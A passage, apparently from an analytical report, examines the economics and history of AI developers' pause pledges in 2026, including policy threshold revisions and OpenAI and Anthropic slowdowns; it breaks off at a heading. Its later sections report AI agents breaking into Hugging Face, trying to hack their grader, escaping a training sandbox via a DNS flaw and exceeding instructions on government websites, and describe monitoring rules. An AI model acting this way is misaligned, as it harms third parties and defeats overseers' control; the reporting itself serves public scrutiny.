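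If a developer paused and rented out its computing capacity, the customers willing to pay the most would probably be other AI developers. A rival could train its own models on the rented machines, so the first developer would lose more by pausing, and the pause would do less to reduce the danger. The developer could rent only to customers such as drug designers or film studios, but it might have to accept a lower price.

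Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that before approving a launch, boards ask the finance chief to calculate the effects of a 90-day delay: which computing bills would continue, what the company would owe its customers, and what would happen to its cash and to executives' pay. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the company can't afford to use its own safeguards.

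Anthropic could afford a short pause. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand before its share offering, and three months of research computing would cost less than 4% of that. A long pause would be harder to afford because, according to Kahn, the company has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. If the larger sum were due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe $6.25 billion a month. It spent about $2 billion a month on all its computing in the first half of 2026, and its third-quarter revenue was about $5.6 billion a month. Most of that revenue comes from customers who can leave with little or no notice. To meet its commitments, Anthropic wrote, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

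These obligations also make a pledge harder to keep the later it falls due. If a developer signs larger contracts every year, a month of stopped research will cost it more when it reaches the threshold than it would have when it made the pledge. The developer could limit this cost by negotiating a right to defer payments or sublet capacity during a safety pause, though suppliers would presumably charge for that right.

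#### Debt and the appetite for risk

Heavy obligations can also distort how a company weighs risk. Suppose a company owes 100 next year. If it pauses, it will certainly have 90. If it continues, it has a 40% chance of having 200 and will otherwise have nothing, which is worse on average, at 80. But the owners will want to continue, because creditors would take all 90 if the company paused, while continuing gives the owners a 40% chance of keeping 100 after the debt is paid.

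Anthropic is not in that position, because it has so much cash and, by Mowshowitz's reading, had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. But owners of any company can ignore part of the damage from a large enough disaster, because the law limits their losses to what they invested. Insurance might not cover the rest. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

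### The share offerings

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering of about $81 billion that Ingram (2026), in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, called the largest share offering ever. The company had priced the shares at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78.

#### What investors were told

American companies must describe their risks to investors before first selling shares to the public. According to Sharma, Anthropic disclosed in its filing that it decides case by case whether to develop or release a model, and that its assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use. A shareholder who later complains about a delayed model will therefore have trouble arguing that the company hid the possibility. If investors took the warning seriously, the price they paid already allowed for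 some delays.

Under Anthropic's current policy, AI-assisted research meets a threshold if it doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic also amended the filing on 10 November to say that it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. About a week later, investors still paid more than the original range. Presumably few of them expected the company to halt.

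Mowshowitz read the October filing closely and concluded that Anthropic's central business plan was to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. He also concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. That was too strong, because a month later Anthropic announced a delay and a short waiting period of its own, though both steps were small.

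#### What public-benefit status permits

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors must balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company's conduct affects. OpenAI took the same legal form in October 2025 (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

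Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the difference with the 2022 sale of Twitter. Elon Musk offered far more than advisers thought the company was worth. Gadinis explains that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought Musk was the wrong person to own it (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). A public benefit charter is meant to spare directors that dilemma.

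Public-benefit status makes less difference for a pause, because courts also give directors of ordinary companies a lot of freedom, and those directors could defend a pause as protecting the business from a disaster. The status does make the defence easier, since directors need not argue that safety will be profitable. But it does not require them to pause. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, members of the public cannot sue directors for giving the public's interests too little weight. Only shareholders can, and they are the people most likely to lose money from a pause.

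Axios suggested in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that Anthropic's legal form might lead some investors to pay less for its shares. Demand still pushed the price above the IPO range, though nobody can know what shares in an ordinary company with the same business would have sold for.

#### Staff who own stock

Outside shareholders cannot vote out Anthropic's management, because the founders hold 50.1% of the general votes, but they can sell their shares if the company pauses. A lower share price would make it harder to keep staff, since AI developers pay them partly in stock. If an engineer is due shares worth $1 million and the price drops by 30%, the company would have to promise 43% more shares to make up the difference, or risk losing the engineer to a rival that had not paused.

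But staff care about more than the value of their stock, as the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest. A pause might help a company keep the researchers who are most worried. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so they would personally lose less from a pause. They would still have some financial motive not to pause, since a higher share price would give them more to donate.

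#### OpenAI's delay

OpenAI was also preparing an offering. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that Altman said on the weekend of 12 September that safety concerns would delay it. That reason makes sense given the stopping condition, because it would be easier for a company to slow down before it has thousands of new shareholders watching its quarterly results. The delay also postponed OpenAI's chance to raise a great deal of money.

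Still, a company that delays a share offering has not promised to pause. It may also have commercial reasons to wait, and OpenAI kept the option of selling its shares later. The delay would be better evidence of willingness to pause if the company used the time to write its right to pause into the terms of the sale.

### How share prices responded

AI shares fell in September 2026 after Amodei, Altman and other executives called for slower development. Martin saw the fall as a strong incentive for companies not to act on their own warnings. On 30 November, Anthropic announced its waiting period and put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares closed at $102.32, up 11.4%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026). One cannot safely conclude from the September fall that investors punish caution, or from the November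 rise that they reward it.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded in September, so the shares that fell were those of other companies, some of which sell chips and computing to AI developers. These suppliers would lose orders if every developer slowed down, but that loss differs from what a developer would lose by pausing. Investors were also reacting to a pause that might not happen. If they see a 5% chance of a pause that would cut a company's value by 40%, its shares should fall by 2%. The shares should fall by the same amount if investors are certain of a pause that would cut the company's value by only 2%, so the fall in price alone is not enough to work out how much harm they expect a pause to do.

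The November rise had too many possible causes to attribute it to any one of them. Amodei proposed federal rules that would slow Anthropic's rivals too, and he announced that more than 100 staff would move from building models to safety and related work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reports rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts were sceptical. But an investor who believed them might have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be very powerful. In that case the shares rose because G was high, and a high G would make a real pause harder.

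The shares were also moving for other reasons. They had dipped below $83 the week before, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so they must have recovered by more than 10% before the announcement. The rise was also far too big to measure the waiting period. For a company worth over a trillion dollars, 11.4% is more than $100 billion, or over 60 times its monthly bill for research computing.

Anthropic also had not announced the kind of pause that a pledge at the threshold might require. It would keep selling its existing models, and Parekh notes that Amodei described the measures as experiments, so investors had little reason to expect a long loss of income. Outsiders would learn much more about how the market values a pause from an unexpected halt of six months or more, announced on a day with no other news.

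Even then, share prices would not reflect the risk of human extinction. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If everyone died, investors who had held cash would be no better off than those who had held shares, so investors have no financial reason to pay less for a company that might cause extinction, or more for one that stops. A board that judged a pause by its effect on the company's share price would therefore leave the worst outcome out of H.

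## How thresholds and pledges were rewritten

A developer that wants to keep going can change what its pledge requires instead of openly breaking it. It usually writes the pledge, runs the tests and announces the results itself, and it can make the change at any of these stages.

Suppose a restaurant owner promises to close the kitchen whenever the refrigerator gets too warm. If the owner never defines "too warm", no reading clearly requires closing. If the limit is 5°C, the owner can choose to check the thermometer only once a week and learn of a failure days late. The owner can also blame a reading of 5.2°C on the thermometer, raise the limit to 8°C, or drop the rule. In each case, the kitchen stays open without the owner technically breaking the rule. Some of these decisions may be right, since thermometers do go wrong and the first limit may have been too strict.

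Developers have treated their thresholds for automated AI research similarly. Anthropic's revisions are the easiest to follow because it publishes each version of its policy with notes on what changed.

### Why a company may not declare a threshold

In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty. Juries that did not want a thief to hang often valued the goods at 39 shillings, even if they were plainly worth more.

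A company with ambiguous test results has a similar incentive. Suppose it loses 20 if it declares that its model has reached a threshold, because it must then pause. If it stays silent, it loses 40 through harm and lost trust when the model has reached the threshold, and nothing when it hasn't. The company should declare only if it thinks the chance that the model has reached the threshold is above one half. If it lost only 2 by declaring, a chance above one in 20 would be enough. When declaring would mean a large loss, staff can delay it without lying by asking for another round of tests.

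According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic said it dropped its pause commitment partly because the commitment gave it a reason not to declare that a higher threshold had been reached. Such a declaration would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause, and avoiding it could have misled the public about the risk.

The company has sometimes erred on the side of caution. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model needed stricter protections, but it applied them because it could no longer rule out the need. But those protections were ready, so they were fairly easy to apply.

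On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had reached the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had made the risk of models pursuing harmful aims acceptably low. It had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its strongest new models whether or not they reached the threshold, and it published such a report on the day of the announcement. This was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, but Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later.

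Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any of its weaker models, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion, which is a weaker criticism than saying the risk was high.

### Anthropic's revisions before 2026

The 2023 policy had no separate threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic made the policy stricter by adding one in version 2.0, in October 2024, because it feared that AI able to advance AI development could outpace the company's ability to evaluate the risks.

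Other changes in version 2.0 loosened the policy. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and keep running without human help. Reaching the threshold had required stronger safeguards, but now required only more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that the ability was less dangerous at that level than it had assumed. The company also lengthened its testing interval from three months to six, and dropped its sixfold safety margin because the science of testing could not support such a precise figure.

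Anthropic admitted at the time that its latest tests had been three days late, and that in one field it had not designed them to establish the sixfold margin. These lapses were small, and rushing tests may well make them less reliable, but the company had failed to follow two of its own rules and then relaxed both.

#### The wider escape clause

Version 2.0 also gave Anthropic a much wider exception than the 2023 one, which had covered only an "extreme emergency". From October 2024 the company could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the American government to act.

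The 2023 exception depends on an emergency that might never happen, whereas the wider one depends on a close rival having weaker safeguards, which is to be expected in any tight race. Anthropic put the wider exception in a footnote, and Williams and Freund conclude that all the company's commitments became conditional in principle.

#### Two thresholds and a security exemption

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect that March, split the company's threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities.

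Anthropic's next revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), took effect on 14 May and no longer required the ASL-3 security standard, the third of the company's safety levels, to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under that standard eight days later. It reasoned that the relevant danger in biology came from large numbers of users, so the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. For the AI R&D-4 threshold, it was worried about models sabotaging the company from within, which does not require theft. Both arguments are reasonable, but the company made them just before it had to meet the standard.

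### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the promise to pause whenever Anthropic's safeguards fell behind its models. It also replaced the two AI research thresholds with one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year. Anthropic had previously used this test for the higher threshold, so the change removed the lower one, which the company had just described as hard to rule out.

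#### The case for dropping it

Anthropic mainly argued that catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave further reasons in a blog post that Williams and Freund discuss. He thought sufficient regulation was unlikely. He stressed how much work even the ASL-3 protections had taken, and said the highest security level defined by the think tank RAND was not currently possible. Under the old policy, Anthropic could therefore have faced a long pause while its rivals kept going.

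The argument about regulation is the strongest of these, because it rests partly on events since 2023. Williams and Freund reply that if only strong rules can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for them, and its efforts seem to fall short of what its own argument requires. The argument about security is a weaker reason to abandon a pause pledge, because such a pledge is meant for cases where a company cannot get its safeguards ready in time.

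Anthropic could have addressed the problem of undeclared thresholds another way, by keeping the consequence of reaching a threshold and letting someone outside the company decide whether a model had reached it. The outsider would have nothing to gain by delaying the decision, though finding one with enough access and expertise would be difficult.

#### What replaced it

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the threshold, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that none of its users, employees or models will cause a catastrophe, but it does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally.

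Anthropic's own public roadmap sets goals and dates for work such as ambitious security research, detailed records of all critical AI development, and better tests of its models' aims. Anthropic calls these public goals, not hard commitments, and grades its own progress, so outsiders have to trust its assessment. The roadmap has led to some finished work. For example, Anthropic runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws, and it planned to build a method by January 2027 for finding ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reported that it had finished the method in October, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons safeguards.

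Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a risk report covering its public models and certain internal ones. In it, Anthropic must explain why the benefits justify the risks. If its case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by the board and by the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

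The pause survives only in conditional form. The table shows when Anthropic must delay a model that has reached the threshold.

| | Rivals have strong safety measures | Rivals have weak safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic is clearly ahead** | Delay until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead | The same |
| **Rivals are close behind or level** | Delay until it matches their safety | No duty to delay |

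The bottom right cell describes the race that people worry about most. It is also the default when Anthropic is unsure, because Anthropic must delay only if it has "clear evidence" of a lead or "strong evidence" of its rivals' safety. A company that was 70% confident that its rivals were careful could reasonably say it lacked strong evidence.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. It described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. That is true, but a pledge to pause makes a difference only if it requires a company to pause when it might otherwise decide not to.

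### What Anthropic had led people to expect

Critics objected, with good evidence, that Anthropic had presented the old commitment as firmer than it now admitted. In September 2023 the company announced that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if its models outpaced its safety procedures. A month later Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued in the essay *RSPs are pauses done right* that such policies were better than an open-ended halt because they set out when to stop and when to start again. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

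Karnofsky described the old commitments as implied, and acknowledged that moving away from them was the biggest change in version 3.0. His description fits the company's 2023 announcement, but the opening of the 2025 policy was much more explicit and didn't mention the exception.

Williams and Freund think that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. If they are right, the escape clause excuses less. When a company makes a firm promise prominently and puts an exception in a footnote, some of the trust it gains rests on a commitment it did not really make. People who relied on the promise have a fair complaint, even if the company complied with every word.

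Their overall verdict is mixed. They reacted badly at first, mainly because dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would copy this change but not the new reports. They became more positive after looking at the alternatives. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They thought it was better for the company to admit that it would probably not pause.

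That seems right if the old pledge had almost no chance of working. But an unreliable pledge can still be useful. If it had raised the chance of a needed pause from 5% to 25%, giving it up for the sake of candour would have been a large loss. Williams and Freund point out that an actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted others to act. They had already thought a pause unlikely, which is partly why they minded the pledge's removal less than other people did. They also suggest that Anthropic could have made more promises on its own without giving up much, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it released models above a certain level.

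### Three definitions in under five months

Anthropic changed its remaining threshold for AI research twice more by July. The definitions since 2025 are as follows.

| Version | How a model, or the company's progress, reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | Lower threshold: AI can do an entry-level researcher's job. Higher threshold: AI dramatically speeds up progress |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
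| 3.1 (April 2026) | AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the best extended pace before AI contributed much |

In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the pace of progress, which takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. For example, if the effective scale of AI development normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold, which is two years of normal growth (9 × 9). This removed an ambiguity, but it also replaced a fixed historical baseline with an estimate of how fast the company would have progressed without AI. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be moving today without its models, while the progress between 2018 and 2024 did happen, even if outsiders can argue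 about its speed.

The July change made the threshold harder to reach. Suppose that before AI helped much, a company's best extended pace was 8 points a year on a capability index. Without AI it would now manage only 6, because ideas have become harder to find, and with AI it manages 13. That is enough to pass the April threshold, which requires 12 points, but not the July threshold, which requires 16. Anthropic also required in July that the trend seem likely to lead to even faster progress, whereas in April it was enough that it "could".

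Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If AI were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress might stay steady and the danger of a runaway loop would be lower. That is a good reason to base the threshold on acceleration, but it doesn't address the danger that people lose track of the research AI does for them, which can also happen at a steady pace. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discussed the revised definitions under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal".

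The same revision let Anthropic show the complete risk report to as few as 200 people, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. The other employees could see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change to protect secrecy in a fast-growing company. If it decided that the threshold had not been reached, fewer employees would be able to check that decision against all the evidence.

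#### How close the company was

The new definition took effect on 8 July. The cut-off date for Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was a week later. According to Zinner, the company estimated in the report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the unpublished version that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97.

The estimate was probably not adjusted to fall just below the threshold. Anthropic gave METR the figures, and most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold. The small margin mainly shows how sensitive such a decision is to error. A 2% error in the estimate would change the answer, and the uncertainty was far larger than that.

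Cotra (2026) later reached the opposite conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arguing from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. METR had found that the company's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, estimated that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as productive to double the pace. Anthropic's staff informally reported about a twelvefold gain, but the company had earlier estimated that a doubling would require about a fortyfold gain. People who agreed about the productivity gain could therefore still disagree about whether Anthropic had reached its threshold.

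#### The November declaration

Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in a document for investors, partly on the basis of forecasts. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. On 26 October, Anthropic had warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have reached the threshold, though it was uncertain.

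The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole programme. A declaration based on forecasts also gives earlier warning than one based on results. But the evidence Anthropic had kept METR from publishing included forecasts for future models, so the public could not check the conclusion.

The declaration fits the earlier calculation about incentives. Anthropic had removed the requirement to pause nine months before, so it had less to lose by declaring a threshold. Staying silent had become riskier, because Anthropic was about to sell shares and companies can be liable for hiding important facts from investors. The evidence had also become stronger, so one cannot tell how much the incentives contributed. The declaration does show that a company may declare a threshold when doing so no longer requires it to pause.

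The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop, because its rivals were close and it had no clear evidence that all of them had strong safeguards. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that at the end of the month the company nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

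### How to classify the revisions

Some of Anthropic's changes seem to reflect what it learned from experience. If it had known in 2023 how long good tests take to develop, it would probably have chosen a longer interval from the start. It also seems to have learned to distinguish faster researchers from faster progress. Anthropic tightened some rules too, as one would expect if it was learning. It added the AI research threshold in 2024, and in April 2026 it gave its trust the power to request outside reviews. Anthropic presented version 3.0 as the product of more than two years' experience.

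The exception for careless rivals dates from October 2024, well before Anthropic thought it was near full automation. If Anthropic had kept its pause pledge and invoked the exception when it reached the threshold, it would have been following its published terms. But it would have had to name the danger, show that a rival's safeguards were weaker and make a case to the government. It avoided these requirements by removing the pledge in advance. The old exception made the change smaller than it looked, but doesn't fully justify it.

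The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause partly fits time inconsistency. By February 2026 Anthropic had gained much of what it could hope to from the pledge. Other companies had followed with their own frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on them. The competition that made a pause unattractive was foreseeable in 2023. Replacing the pledge with a more modest one was then what Strotz called consistent planning.

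A serious objection to this reading is that the 2023 pledge may have been a bad promise rather than a time-inconsistent one. Anthropic now argues that stopping alone could make the world less safe. If that is right, it would never have gained from being bound to stop. The failure of regulation supports this objection, because pausing alone looks better to a developer that expects the law to restrain the others later.

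The removal of AI R&D-4 is harder to defend on these grounds. At that threshold, Anthropic had to produce a written argument that its safeguards were adequate. Competition can explain why a company won't pause alone, but writing such an argument is far less demanding than pausing and gives rivals little advantage. The new risk reports contain much of the same analysis, but Anthropic no longer has to show that the risk is acceptable. It dropped this requirement while it was finding it hard to prove that the requirement did not apply. Of all the revisions, this one looks most like a retreat prompted by an approaching threshold, although Anthropic could reply that the threshold was too vague to be worth keeping.

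### OpenAI's higher threshold

OpenAI has changed its framework less often, and it has kept an explicit halt. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI could continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was below Critical. A model could reach Critical by, for example, doing AI research on its own about as well as OpenAI's staff, and fast enough to cause recursive self-improvement. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this definition with a superhuman research agent, or a fivefold speed-up that lasts for several months. Superhuman ability is a higher standard than matching the staff, but the old definition also required a dangerous speed, so it is unclear how far OpenAI moved the threshold.

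OpenAI and Anthropic ended up with nearly opposite designs. At twice the normal pace, Anthropic must report and carry out its safety plans but may continue. OpenAI must stop at Critical, but it could work at four times the 2024 pace for years without reaching the fivefold test. By the reasoning about juries, OpenAI has the stronger incentive to find that a model falls just short of Critical, particularly since its own management makes that decision. A threshold that triggers modest duties early and a halt later would reduce this problem, and OpenAI's High level partly does this by requiring better security.

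The April 2025 revision also introduced OpenAI's exception for rivals, which is narrower in one respect than the exception Anthropic had adopted six months before. OpenAI may relax its requirements only after a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, whereas Anthropic could act when a rival was on course to build one. The difference could matter a great deal for automated research, because a developer with an excellent automated researcher may prefer to keep it for its own use, and an unreleased system does not trigger OpenAI's exception.

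In August 2026, around the time it held back some of its training, OpenAI was rewriting the framework after a security breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The rewrite might make the rules stricter, since it followed an incident. For self-improvement, the April 2025 text is the baseline for any replacement, because OpenAI wrote it before the breach and before it rated any model Critical. A speed-up threshold above fivefold, a weaker word than "halt", or an exception that covers rivals' unreleased systems would deserve particular attention.

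### Google DeepMind's wording

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has two levels for automated AI research. AI reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of "any team" of Google researchers trying to improve AI, at a similar cost.

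The fixed baseline makes the acceleration level easier to check than Anthropic's current threshold. But Google DeepMind can apply the level only after progress has sped up, while Anthropic can act on a forecast, as it did in November. Google DeepMind also promises less than OpenAI. It reviews the safety case before using a model that reaches this level widely inside the company, but Stelling and colleagues scored its commitment to halt development at only 10%.

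The automation level is also ambiguous in a way that could change when it takes effect. "Any team" could mean that AI can replace at least one team, or that it can replace every team. AI might be able to replace a small group doing routine engineering years before it could replace the company's most inventive researchers.

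## The slowdowns of 2026 and what they cost

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its training twice, and Anthropic delayed one training run and adopted a short waiting period for new models.

| Slowdown | What prompted it | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | An attack by its agents on Hugging Face, and the hacking ability of its Astra model | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, its largest planned run and much work involving Astra | Two weeks for the models meant for release, longer for the rest |
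| OpenAI, September | An agent's escape from a training environment, and misbehaviour on government websites | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, training delay | A decision to raise its safety standard | The start of one training run | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, waiting period | Concern about full recursive self-improvement | Use of each new model to improve later ones | 14 days for each model |

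### OpenAI's summer pause

In July 2026 Hugging Face caught and contained an AI agent that had broken into its systems. OpenAI investigated and found that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. To test their hacking skills, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse to attack computers. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them.

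OpenAI responded by stopping its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided job by job what could resume. OpenAI used the two-week pause in reinforcement learning to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Safety research was among the first work to move to the new, more secure systems.

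On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In a statement reproduced by Rep. Lieu's office, OpenAI said it could not rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

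It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise. Its framework calls for a halt to further development at the Critical level, but the company stopped only some of its work on Astra. It also made clear that it would eventually release the model, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed the rating and was acting early. It gave Astra the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra early that month. OpenAI was therefore almost ready to release the model by the time it made the rating official, so the rating probably delayed the release very little, and the precautions it had taken since August delayed it more.

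OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it did not publish a total. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. If a company monitored everything it ran on a fixed number of computers, its models would do about 17% less work. Unlike a two-week pause, this slowdown lasts as long as the monitoring does.

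The monitoring can also trigger small pauses. If it raises an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. Stopping is therefore the default when the evidence is unclear. At a capability threshold, the default is usually to continue, because a company has to stop only after it decides that the model has reached the threshold.

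Outsiders could learn more about the attack than about the pause. Hugging Face had detected the break-in, and METR later investigated it. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay Astra, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's own account of which training runs it had stopped.

### The September statements

In September, Amodei, Altman and other executives called for slower development. Some of their statements were endorsements, meaning views about what the whole industry or governments should do, rather than commitments about what their own companies would do even if nobody else joined in.

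In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted every leading company to behave as if the incident had happened to it. He endorsed common limits on the pace of AI progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. But he committed Anthropic only to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, according to Amodei. This makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not itself slow development.

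Altman told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for advanced AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Shortly after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Outlook Business reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also called for common safety standards. Releasing a new model is compatible with calling for common standards, since they would restrain OpenAI's rivals too. But an executive can safely endorse rules that may never exist, so these endorsements are weak evidence of what OpenAI would do alone.

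Google DeepMind and xAI have made weaker written commitments, and a call for restraint from the head of either company does not change its obligations. In their 2025 frameworks, Google DeepMind committed only weakly to halting development, and xAI wrote that it "may" shut down a dangerous system.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI stopped again within weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching federal government websites (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Some had found developer keys for data held by the Department of Education, although they gathered only public information. Others had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems,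 said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. News of the pause came a few hours after the disclosure.

The websites may not have been the main reason for the pause. Constantin reports that OpenAI later said it paused after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) adds that experimental models had exploited a flaw in DNS, the internet's address system, to reach outside services. It also reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which would put the start of the pause at about 20 September, several days before OpenAI announced it.

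The September pause was shorter than the summer one but broader in one respect, because OpenAI also stopped using its most advanced models internally. A company needs to use its models internally to automate its research, so stopping this interrupts the self-improvement loop more directly than delaying a release does. The pause therefore resembled what a pledge on automated research might require, although a security failure had prompted it.

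OpenAI had said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It tightened its security and barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The company announced this on 23 October, about three weeks after training had restarted, according to Radar Digital. During those weeks, outsiders could easily have thought the pause was still in force. OpenAI alone decided whether it was confident enough to resume. It warned that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

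OpenAI later said that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". That is plausible, but the loss was probably small. Eleven days of progress at the usual rate is worth about 0.4 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and less than one point even at twice that rate. By 17 November OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic at the top of the index, though it might have been ahead without the two pauses.

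### Anthropic's delay

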